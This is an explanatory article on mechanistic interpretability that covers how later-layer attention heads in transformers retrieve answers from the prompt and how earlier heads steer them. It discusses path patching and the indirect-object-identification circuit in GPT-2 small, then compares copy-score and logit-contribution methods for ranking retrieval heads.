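# How later-layer attention heads retrieve answers in transformers, and how they combine with earlier computation

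## How attention heads move information through a transformer

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its attention heads are the components that carry information from one place in the text to another. When the answer to a question is already in the prompt, a small set of heads in the later layers often retrieves it and makes the model more likely to predict it. Earlier heads help determine which word in the prompt is the right one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, have spent several years locating both groups of heads.

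*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) tested language models on variants of a story that psychologists use to find out whether children can reason about false beliefs. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, she will look in the basket because she missed the move. If she had stayed and watched, she would look in the box. Both "basket" and "box" appear in the prompt in either version, so a model that answers correctly needs some way to copy a word from the prompt and some way to register whether Sally was watching. The copying could work the same way in both versions, but what the model registers about Sally must differ. It is therefore plausible that different parts of the network do these two jobs. The open questions are whether they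 do and, if so, how the result of one reaches the other.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the tokenizer of Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability" (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026, *HeadVis*). An embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The model then keeps one running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

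Each layer changes the stream in two steps. A row of attention heads works in parallel, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a block of ordinary artificial neurons) processes each position separately. If x is the stream as it enters a layer, then, in the simplified form that Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) give in their survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*,

x′ = x + (sum of the outputs of all heads in the layer)

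x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ enters the next layer. Both steps add. The stream at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything that every earlier layer has written, which is why Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A head in layer 5 can leave a vector that a head in layer 40 reads directly. Heads also tend not to get in each other's way, because each one reads and writes through a narrow slice of the stream, typically between a tenth and a hundredth of its width.

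The model makes its prediction at the final position, the last token of the prompt. An unembedding matrix holds one row u_y for every token y in the vocabulary, and the dot product of that row with the final vector gives the token's raw score, or logit:

logit(y) = u_y · x_final

A softmax, which exponentiates every score and divides each result by the total, turns the logits into probabilities. A logit difference of d between two candidate tokens means odds of e^d to 1 between them. Since x_final is a sum, each logit is approximately a sum too, with one term for each head and each MLP. The sum is only approximate because real models rescale the vector just before the unembedding. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used the uncorrected terms because they found correcting for the rescaling too complicated.

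MLPs never move anything between positions. Whatever the final position contains about Sally, or about baskets, attention heads have brought there.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

A head multiplies the stream by three matrices. At the position i that does the reading it forms a query, and at every position j that it could read it forms a key and a value:

q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_j = W_K x_j,  v_j = W_V x_j

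The dot product of query and key is the attention score of position j. A softmax over the scores gives weights A_ij that add up to 1, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values, which a fourth matrix maps back into the stream:

A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m)

output_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j

The sums run over position i and the positions before it, because these models cannot use later positions. Implementations also divide the scores by a constant first, but this doesn't affect the argument. "Reading", "looking" and "writing" are just the field's shorthand for these multiplications.

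Elhage and colleagues observed that the four matrices always act in pairs. When position i reads from position j, the attention score is x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j, so the product W_Qᵀ W_K, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. Position j then contributes A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j to the head's output, so the product W_O W_V, called the OV circuit, determines what the head writes. The reading position affects only the weight A_ij, not the vector (W_O W_V) x_j that it scales.

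That restriction causes visible errors in very small models. Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with a single attention layer and found heads that raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". Because the head cannot favor "mind" only after "in" and "bay" only after "at", it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

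Putting the two circuits together gives the amount that a head adds to one answer's logit from one source position. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, write it as

φ_j(y) = A_ij · (u_y · W_O v_j)

The QK circuit determines how much a head attends to each token, and the OV circuit determines what the head writes from it. A head helps to retrieve an answer only if both are right. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with a question whose answer is "Yuki" and a passage that mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki", because what it writes has almost no component in the direction that raises that logit. Another head puts a weight of only 0.08 on the same words but adds 1.3 to the logit, so choosing between the heads by attention weight would pick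 the wrong one.

### The basket and the box

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a head at the final position of the marble story can attend to only two earlier positions, one that stores "basket" and has the key (1, 0), and one that stores "box" and has the key (0, 1). In the version where Sally misses the move, the query is (2, 0), so the scores are 2 and 0. Since e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39 ≈ 0.88 for the basket and 1/8.39 ≈ 0.12 for the box.

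Suppose also that the OV circuit would add 5 to the logit of "basket" if the head attended only to the first position, and 5 to the logit of "box" if it attended only to the second. The head then adds 4.4 to "basket" and 0.6 to "box", a difference of 3.8. If the rest of the model contributes equally to both logits, "basket" is about 45 times as likely as "box".

If Sally watches the move, the query becomes (0, 2). The scores are then 0 and 2, the two attention weights swap, and the logit difference falls from 3.8 to −3.8, so the model answers "box". The keys, the values and all the matrices stay the same. Only the query changes, and it contains neither word. A signal that specifies which stored item to fetch without containing the item is called a pointer.

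The head also outputs "box" if the query stays at (2, 0) and the stored values are exchanged, so that the first position supplies "box". The difference is again −3.8, and the head's output is the same as when the query was changed, so the output alone doesn't show which change was made. Making both changes at once gives "basket" again. The effects of the two changes therefore do not add in this toy example, since each alone moves the logit difference by −7.6 but both together leave it unchanged.

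### How one head acts on another

Something has to change the query. A later head computes its query, keys and values from the residual stream, and the stream contains whatever earlier heads have written, so an earlier head can affect a later one in three ways. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, defines them compactly, following Elhage and colleagues:

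- Query composition: the earlier head's output feeds into the later head's query and alters where the later head looks.
- Key composition: the output feeds into the key at a position that the later head might read, and alters how well that position matches a given query.
- Value composition: the output feeds into the value, and alters what the later head carries back.

Any of the three could solve the marble story. An earlier head might write "she missed it" at the final position, which would make the query match the basket. It might instead mark the basket's position as the last place Sally saw the marble, so that a query that is the same in every story can find it. Or the fetching head might always read from the token "Sally", where earlier heads have already written the right word. Much of the experimental work on retrieval heads consists of distinguishing these mechanisms, since they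 produce the same outward behaviour.

In the smallest well-understood case, an early head changes the keys that a later head matches against. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and, later, "Ada" again. In an early layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token, so the position of "Lovelace" also records that the preceding token was "Ada". In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the second "Ada". That query matches the key at "Lovelace", because the key now reflects the preceding token, and the head's OV circuit copies "Lovelace" to the output. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. The heads also worked on repeated strings of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

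Larger models have them too, in less literal forms. Luger and colleagues looked at a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that, on one poem, attends from the last piece of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matches on an "ee" sound at the end of a line, and its OV circuit copies the line break, so the abstraction is entirely in where the head attends.

Luger and colleagues also traced a case of key composition that attention weights alone could not have explained, because the token at a position can be a poor guide to the information stored there. One head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. Another head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity earlier in the text, and the attending head responds to places that do not belong together. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the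 attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

Heads can also work together without composition because their outputs add up in the residual stream. Adhikari trained tiny attention-only models on sequences containing two names, one of them repeated, where the model had to produce the name that appeared only once. A model with one layer and one head gave each name a probability of about one half; it copied the names but did not distinguish the correct one. A model with two heads in the same layer solved the task perfectly, although neither head could read the other's output. Roughly, one head wrote (correct + wrong) and the other wrote (correct − wrong), so the wrong name cancelled when the outputs were added. When Adhikari placed the two heads in successive layers, the later head used the earlier head's output mainly to compute its queries and keys.

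Finding one group of heads that fetches and another that selects doesn't show how the two work together. The selecting heads might steer the fetching heads, so that fetching depends on an earlier selecting step. Or the two groups might write to the output independently, with the right answer emerging only when their contributions are added.

### Patching, ablation and direct effects

Telling such cases apart requires intervening on a running model, mainly through activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation, such as one head's output, with the saved one. The experimenter then measures how far the logits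 move from "Rome" towards "Paris". The method finds only components that treat the two prompts differently, so the choice of prompts determines what it can find. In the marble toy example, patching the head's output from the version where Sally watches into the version where she doesn't would shift the logit difference by 7.6 towards "box". Patching only its query would have the same effect, and patching only its values would have none, since both versions store the same words.

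Ablation removes a head's contribution instead of exchanging it. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of prompts. Wang and colleagues prefer the mean because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the usual level of a head's output. Mean ablation also keeps any part of the output that is the same across the prompts. With equal numbers of both marble stories in the average, the toy head adds 2.5 to both "basket" and "box", so it still favours containers but no longer favours either one.

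"Ablation" also covers some looser practices. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point (2026)*, a study of models that process images, contrasts zeroing a head's output with masking its query, which disrupts where the head attends but can leave it still writing some output. In the toy example, the head still adds 2.5 to each word when the query is set to zero. Gema and colleagues' mean ablation also acts on the query. An ablation that leaves part of the output intact can make a head seem less necessary than it is.

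A component's effect on the output can be direct or indirect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale? (2023)* explains the difference with three nodes: A affects B directly, and also affects C, which in turn affects B. Setting A to a new value shows its total effect on B, while changing only what passes along the link from A to B isolates the direct effect. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate direct effects for attention heads, and used it to find heads in GPT-2 small that copy a person's name straight to the output, which they named name mover heads. A head that only changes another head's query may have no direct effect on the answer, so a search by direct effect will find the heads that retrieve the answer but can easily miss those that select which answer to retrieve.

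### Two meanings of "retrieval head"

The literature uses "retrieval head" in two senses. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long text, asked a model about it, and tracked attention while the model answered. A head scores each time the token it attends to most is in the hidden sentence and matches the token the model is producing. Heads identified this way are copy-scored retrieval heads. The test takes little compute, but it relies on where a head attends and misses heads like the one that reads "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki".

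Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define retrieval heads by their causal effect instead. They patch heads between prompts that follow the same abstract rule but call for different tokens, and they use the term for late heads whose output shifts the answer accordingly. On their account, the queries and keys of these heads carry an abstract variable, such as "the first item of the pattern", and the values carry the actual token. Sahin and colleagues also use the term in this causal sense. The two kinds of retrieval head can overlap, but a result about one may not apply to the other. In this report, an answer-retrieval head is any head whose output at the final position carries the answer token, however it was found. An upstream head is an earlier head that represents something that helps determine the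 answer, such as whether Sally was watching.

Either label also describes what a head does on a particular task. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had identified as copying the label of the correct option to the output when the model answers multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. Their best guess is that the head more generally helps the model repeat material it has already marked as relevant, but they could not describe this behaviour precisely enough to test it.

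## Tracing the output backwards in GPT-2 small

In 2022, Wang and colleagues gave the first full account of late heads that retrieve an answer under the control of earlier heads. They studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". As in the marble story, both candidate answers are in the prompt. John appears twice and Mary once, which indicates that Mary is the right answer.

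Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, each with the names in both orders, and filled in random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts. Its average probability was only 49%, because most of the remaining probability went to continuations other than the two names.

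"Interpretability in the Wild" traces the model's output backwards from the logits. It first finds the heads that write the answer, then the heads that influence those, and so on back to the names in the prompt.

### Path patching

Path patching changes a head's output along one route only, from a chosen sender to a chosen receiver. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues made a comparison prompt from the same template with three unrelated names, along the lines of "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name repeats, so nothing singles out one name as the answer. They then took each head in turn as the sender:

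1. They ran the model on both prompts and saved all the activations.
2. They ran the original prompt again, with the sender's output replaced by its output on the comparison prompt. They held every other attention head at its original output and let the MLPs recompute.
3. During that run, they recorded what the receiver would have computed from the altered residual stream.
4. They ran the original prompt one last time, inserted only the recorded value at the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and measured the logit difference.

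Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route through them, but a "direct" effect can still pass through MLPs. The receiver can be the final state of the residual stream, which gives the sender's direct effect on the logits, or the query, key or value input of a later head. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts and took a large drop in the logit difference as a sign that the model relies on that route.

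### The heads that write the name

Only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect when the logits were the receiver. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 cut the logit difference sharply. (The numbering starts at zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer.) Patching two others, 10.7 and 11.10, raised it, because these "negative" heads lower the logits of the names they attend to.

A direct effect on the logits doesn't show that a head copies anything, so Wang and colleagues tested the three helpful heads separately. From the final position, the heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. The more a head attended to a name, the more its output pointed towards that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. To test whether the heads would copy any name they attended to, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP, and multiplied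 it by the head's OV circuit, as if the head attended only to that name. They converted the result into logits and checked whether the name was among the top five. A head's copy score is the share of names that pass this test. All three heads, known as name mover heads, scored above 95%, against less than 20% for an average head.

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) reached the same classification from the weights alone. It also found that each of these heads implements many other relations, so they move names on this task but probably have other functions too.

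### The heads that choose the name

A name mover copies whichever name it attends to, so the choice between Mary and John must come from its queries or its keys. Wang and colleagues investigated only the queries, reasoning that "Mary" comes so early in the prompt that its key is unlikely to contain much about the task. They did not test this experimentally, and later work has partly overturned it.

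Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) stood out when the name movers' queries were the receiver. When Wang and colleagues patched the path from all four at once, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". They called the four S-inhibition heads, with S for subject, because in the normal run they keep the name movers' attention off the subject's name.

Influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so a head in layer 8 can feed a head in layer 9 but not the reverse. Wang and colleagues showed that the model uses this connection by changing only what the four heads contributed to the name movers' queries. The name movers then attended differently, and the model's preference for the correct answer weakened.

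The S-inhibition heads attend from the final position mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They might pass on the name itself, so that the name movers attend less to "John" wherever it occurs, or a position, so that the name movers attend less to that place in the prompt whatever name is there. To test which, Wang and colleagues patched in the four heads' outputs from prompts that preserve one kind of information and change the other. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the repeated name but moves the first "John" to the other name's position. Replacing all the names with random ones, while keeping the pattern of repetition, preserves the position but changes the name.

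| Name information in the patched output | Position unchanged | Position inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Original repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name in the prompt | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The numbers are logit differences, and a negative one means that the model now prefers the wrong name. Position has the larger effect. Inverting it is enough to make the model answer "John", while inverting the name information alone leaves "Mary" ahead. A simple sum fits all six cells fairly well:

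logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one. T is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the prompt. The average error is 7% of the baseline. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this equation as its reference model of the four heads. The two nearly additive signals both come from the S-inhibition heads. These heads act largely through the name movers' attention, so the near-additivity doesn't imply that their effect adds to the name movers' effect.

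The position appears to be relative. When Wang and colleagues lengthened the start of the prompt but kept the distance between the two Johns the same, patching changed the logit difference only from 3.56 to 3.57.

### Where the position comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but pass on the location of the first, so something must have brought that information to the second "John" beforehand. Wang and colleagues patched paths into the S-inhibition heads' values and found two pairs of heads that act at the second "John". The duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John", and the induction heads attend to the token just after it.

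Patching the outputs of these heads from prompts with an altered position reproduced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while patching from prompts with a different name in the same place reproduced less than 8%. These heads therefore supply the position and very little information about the name. The induction heads' output is a pointer here, although Wang and colleagues did not work out how these heads encode the position.

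This is serial composition in three steps, each using the output of the one before. Early heads record, at the second "John", where the name occurred before. The S-inhibition heads move this information to the final position through their values. There it enters the name movers' queries, and the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy the name.

### How much the circuit explains

Wang and colleagues count 26 heads in seven classes in their preprint, but 28 heads in the conference abstract. Later studies mostly use the 26. To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it, using averages over the three-name prompts. The circuit's logit difference was then 87% of the full model's, a drop of 0.46.

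That figure doesn't show that the circuit is complete, because a smaller circuit, without the negative heads or the "backup" heads that take over when others fail, matched the full model about as well. Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model and compared the results. The two mostly stayed alike when the removed heads were a random subset or a whole class. But a search for the worst cases found mixed sets of heads whose removal left the two as much as 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out some part of the model that helps with the task.

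All the MLPs stayed active in these tests. Removing every MLP after the first layer lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the MLPs matter, but the circuit does not explain how.

The account did lead to a correct prediction. If the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With a control sentence that repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing anything about the circuit.

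### The same heads on another task

A circuit for one sentence pattern in one small model would be of limited interest if every task used a different circuit. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) first repeated the analysis on the larger GPT-2 Medium and found the same kinds of heads in the same arrangement. They then studied a task called Colored Objects. The prompt gives one worked example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

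The late heads that copy the colour are largely the ones that copy the name in the other task, but different heads direct them. Merullo and colleagues found that "content gatherer" heads collect the object and the word "color" from the question and steer the movers towards the right answer, whereas the inhibition heads in the name task steer them away from a wrong one. When the researchers blocked attention from the final position to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what random choice among three colours would give. Among the top 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78%) were common to both. The percentage depends on that cut-off, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

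On the Colored Objects task, GPT-2 Medium always outputs one of the three colours, but it outputs the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads are active on this task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the correct one. So Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, with half their attention on each. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head gave 78.1%.

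The experimenters had to know the right answer to place the attention, so the model could not use this intervention by itself to improve its accuracy. The negative head also acts directly on the logits, so its share of the gain is not evidence of how heads influence one another. The change in the mover heads is better evidence. After the intervention, they attended less to the wrong colours, by 8.7% on average, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The link from inhibition heads to mover heads therefore works on this task, even though the model normally fails to use it. Merullo and colleagues speculate that this is because the information about which object is wanted arrives only after the layers that contain the inhibition heads.

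How far this extends beyond the GPT-2 family is less clear. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 370-million-parameter Mamba model, which has no attention heads and solves the names task differently. The model shifts each name one position forward and does the main computation in its 39th layer.

### The channel between the heads

Path patching establishes that the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries, but not what form the message takes in the residual stream. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for it in the weights of GPT-2 small. Elhage and colleagues had proposed a score for how well one head's output fits what a later head reads:

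score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

For the S-inhibition heads, W₁ is the earlier head's OV circuit and W₂ is the later head's QK circuit. Vectors are written as rows, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score was mostly noise when applied to whole heads, and heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

The signal appeared once Merullo and colleagues split each matrix with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites it as a sum of simple pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction. An attention head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pieces. One piece of head 8.6 fitted name mover 9.9 far better than the rest, with a fit five standard deviations above the average, and the other S-inhibition heads showed the same pattern. Deleting a head's best-fitting piece generally lowered the name mover's preference for the right name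 by 7 to 14%, measured as its attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". The exception was head 7.3, where deleting the piece had little effect by itself.

Since each piece writes along a single line, the experimenters could replace a head's whole output with a chosen point on that line. For head 8.10, moving the point one way made the name mover avoid the first name in the prompt, and moving it the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of what the names were. The inserted vector came from the weights and contained nothing about Mary or John. This is among the clearest demonstrations of a pointer in the literature, and it is a concrete example of the larger position effect in the table above.

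Patching along a chosen direction can mislead, because the patch may work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. As a check, Merullo and colleagues swapped only these directions between closely matched prompts. The logit difference fell by 97.5%, but the answer changed to the other name in only 35% of cases. These directions therefore account for much, but not all, of the model's choice between the names.

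They also tested longer lists, using prompts that name several objects, then repeat all but one in a different order, so that the model has to supply the missing one. Three of the inhibition directions span a small space in which different regions make the name mover attend to the first object, the second and so on. With around nine or ten objects, the regions become thin and start to break up. By choosing the region for the correct object, the experimenters raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%, and on eight-object lists to about 51%, which is roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on four-object lists. Here too they supplied the position of the answer. But the crowding of the regions is a plausible reason why the model gets worse as lists grow, which one would not expect from its architecture alone.

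### When the prompt changes

The original circuit describes average behavior over templated prompts, and several later studies have looked for behavior that the average hides. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) used prompts in which both names repeat. A procedure that discards repeated names should fail on these. GPT-2 small still preferred the right name about 89% of the time, with a logit difference of 2.12, and the isolated circuit had a larger logit difference of 2.72. Adding a third "Mary" widened the gap between them, with logit differences of 1.23 for the model and 3.17 for the circuit.

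Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's advantage over the full model to the way experimenters isolate a circuit, which is to replace activity on every path outside it with an average. The only path left into the duplicate token heads then starts from the second "John", so the ablation itself marks John as the name to avoid. In the intact model, head 8.6 divides its attention between the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John". When Nainani and colleagues derived new circuits for the new prompts, they found all 26 of the original heads, with 10 or 20 added connections from the extra Marys.

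The connections vary even within the original format. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt, without comparison prompts. For each head that attends strongly to some position, the method lists what every earlier component contributes to that attention along each direction, then removes the largest contributions until the attention falls below a threshold. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, according to whether the right name comes first or second in the prompt. Name mover 9.9 appears in both groups, but the signals reaching its query have roughly opposite directions. We would expect this if a single line encodes "first name" at one end and "second name" at the other, as *Talking Heads* found.

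When the right name comes second, four heads also write a signal at that name, and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final position. The match between key and query then makes head 9.9 attend to the name. On these prompts, the key at the right name therefore contains task information, contrary to what Wang and colleagues assumed. An automated labelling system described the signal at the name as "second item in a parallel pair", but Franco and colleagues treat such labels as suggestive because a language model both wrote and judged them.

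In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits grouped by the wording of the prompt template rather than by the order of the names. In mGPT, a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same heads, but some of the signals between those heads were language-specific.

### What happens when the model is wrong

GPT-2 small makes so few mistakes on this task that a circuit can match its average performance almost perfectly without explaining any of them. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the 26-head circuit with the full model on 26,000 new prompts. The two gave the same answer in 99.3% of the cases that the model got right, but in only 14.2% of the 225 that it got wrong. The circuit answered most of those 225 correctly.

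A search for missing pieces found 63 combinations of a head and a position to add to the circuit. The extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors but did 0.4 percentage points worse on the correct cases. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name reproduced 20.4%.

The added heads feed the same late heads. Zhang and colleagues could produce 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors in the original circuit by changing only what the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers' queries through their attention to the second "John". Part of the disturbance comes, unexpectedly, from the object being given. Replacing the object with "snack" in the added heads' input restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the replacement, 68 of those corrections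 disappeared. It is unclear what about the objects causes the errors.

A smaller share of the errors comes through the keys. Five heads in the first layer alter what the model stores at the right name, and restoring only the name movers' keys at that position reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Restoring the keys anywhere else reproduced none. Together with the traces by Franco and colleagues, these results suggest that the keys also help steer the name movers, though the queries remain the main route.

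### Is there only one circuit?

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Chen and colleagues trained a search procedure to find a small set of connections in GPT-2 that solves the names task with every other connection set to zero, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets contain 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share 96, or 4.1% of their union. With either set alone, the model scores the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. Deleting either set leaves the rest of the model at about 46% accuracy, close to chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid accounts of a behaviour, and that researchers should stop describing it as the mechanism.

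This is a serious problem for any claim that the 26 heads are the only parts of GPT-2 small that can do the task. It matters less for the link between S-inhibition heads and name movers. A search that rewards solving the task in isolation can find a combination of connections that the intact model never uses, since the score measures only whether the model ranks "Mary" above "John". Wang and colleagues instead tested the link by altering one route into the name movers' queries while leaving the rest of the model in place, and they saw the attention move from one name to the other.

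## Scoring heads by where they look and what they write

Path patching requires a carefully matched pair of prompts and a separate run for every head on every route, which is slow when a model has a thousand heads and prompts are thousands of tokens long. A faster method is to score each head from an ordinary run, rank the heads, and remove the top ones to see whether the model can still answer.

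### The needle and the haystack

Wu and colleagues based the copy score described earlier on the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack). One of their needles is the claim that San Francisco's best activity is eating a sandwich in Dolores Park.

A head copies a token if it attends most to that token in the needle while the model writes it. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h is the set that head h copies, then

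retrieval score of h = |g_h| / |k|

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, varying the needle, its position and the length of the text (1,000 to 50,000 tokens). They called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. About 3 to 6% of heads met this threshold (the paper's abstract gives under 5%), and roughly half to three quarters scored exactly zero.

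They then masked the top 20 heads in a version of Meta's Llama 2 7B further trained on long texts. Its score on the test fell to 63.6, compared with 94.7 when they masked 20 random heads. The model still wrote fluent sentences but gave wrong answers, such as going to the beach, so the heads seem to matter more for finding the fact than for writing English. The loss was gradual. With some of the heads masked, the model might mention the sandwich but omit the park, and the score dropped below 50 only after they masked more than 50 heads.

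The ranking stays similar after further training. Scores in a base model and in its chat or long-context version correlate above 0.8, which suggests that the heads form during the original training. The correlation between model families is close to zero, but that comparison is less informative because head 7 of layer 12 in one model has no particular counterpart in another.

### Answers that are not copies

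The copy score works when the answer is a string to repeat, but it fails when the model has to infer the answer, because a head can then read one word and write another. Gema and colleagues measured this on NoLiMa, a version of the needle test in which the question shares no wording with the needle, so the model has to use the needle's meaning. The best head's copy score was 0.97 on the ordinary test and 0.03 on NoLiMa.

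In their example, a head reads "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki". The words themselves don't specify a person, but by the later layers their position can also hold information that earlier heads have brought there. The head reads this stored information, while the copy score checks only which token was originally at that position.

Logit-Contribution Scoring, or LOCOS, starts instead from the quantity φ_j defined earlier, the amount that a head's OV output adds to the correct answer's logit from source position j. For a needle that fills n of the N available positions, the method compares

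Φ⁺ = Σ φ_j over the needle

Φ⁻ = n / (N − n) · Σ φ_j over all other positions

and the head's score is the average of Φ⁺ − Φ⁻ over every step at which the model produces a correct answer token. The subtraction removes heads that favour the answer wherever they look, for example because it is a common word.

In Gema and colleagues' illustration, a 12-token needle sits in a text of 3,000 tokens. The needle contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 positions together contribute 58.3. Rescaled to 12 tokens, the 58.3 becomes 0.23, so the contrast is about 4.5. But the rest of the text still adds over 12 times as much in total as the needle. A high LOCOS score therefore means that the needle contributes unusually much per token, but most of the head's support for the answer may still come from elsewhere.

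Gema and colleagues show that the copy score is a yes-or-no version of LOCOS if a head writes exactly the token it attends to, different tokens have nearly perpendicular unembedding directions, and the head concentrates its attention on one position. The first condition fails when the answer has to be inferred rather than copied.

To compare the rankings, they ablated the top heads in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 1,152 heads, and tested it on 800 new NoLiMa questions. They scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much of the correct answer appears, in order, in the model's output.

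| Heads ablated in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L with 50 heads ablated |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top heads by copy score, found on the ordinary needle test | 0.292 |
| Top heads by copy score, found on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Top heads by attention alone, needle against the rest | 0.148 |
| Top heads by LOCOS | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The fourth row is a control that keeps the contrast between the needle and the rest but replaces φ_j with the plain attention weight. Comparing it with the row above, which uses the same questions, suggests that more than half of LOCOS's advantage in this model comes from the contrast and the remainder from taking account of what the head writes. The control did about as well as LOCOS on two of the other five models and better on Gemma-3-27B, where ablating 20 heads left the score at 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Taking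 account of what the head writes makes the ranking more reliable across models, but it doesn't help on every model.

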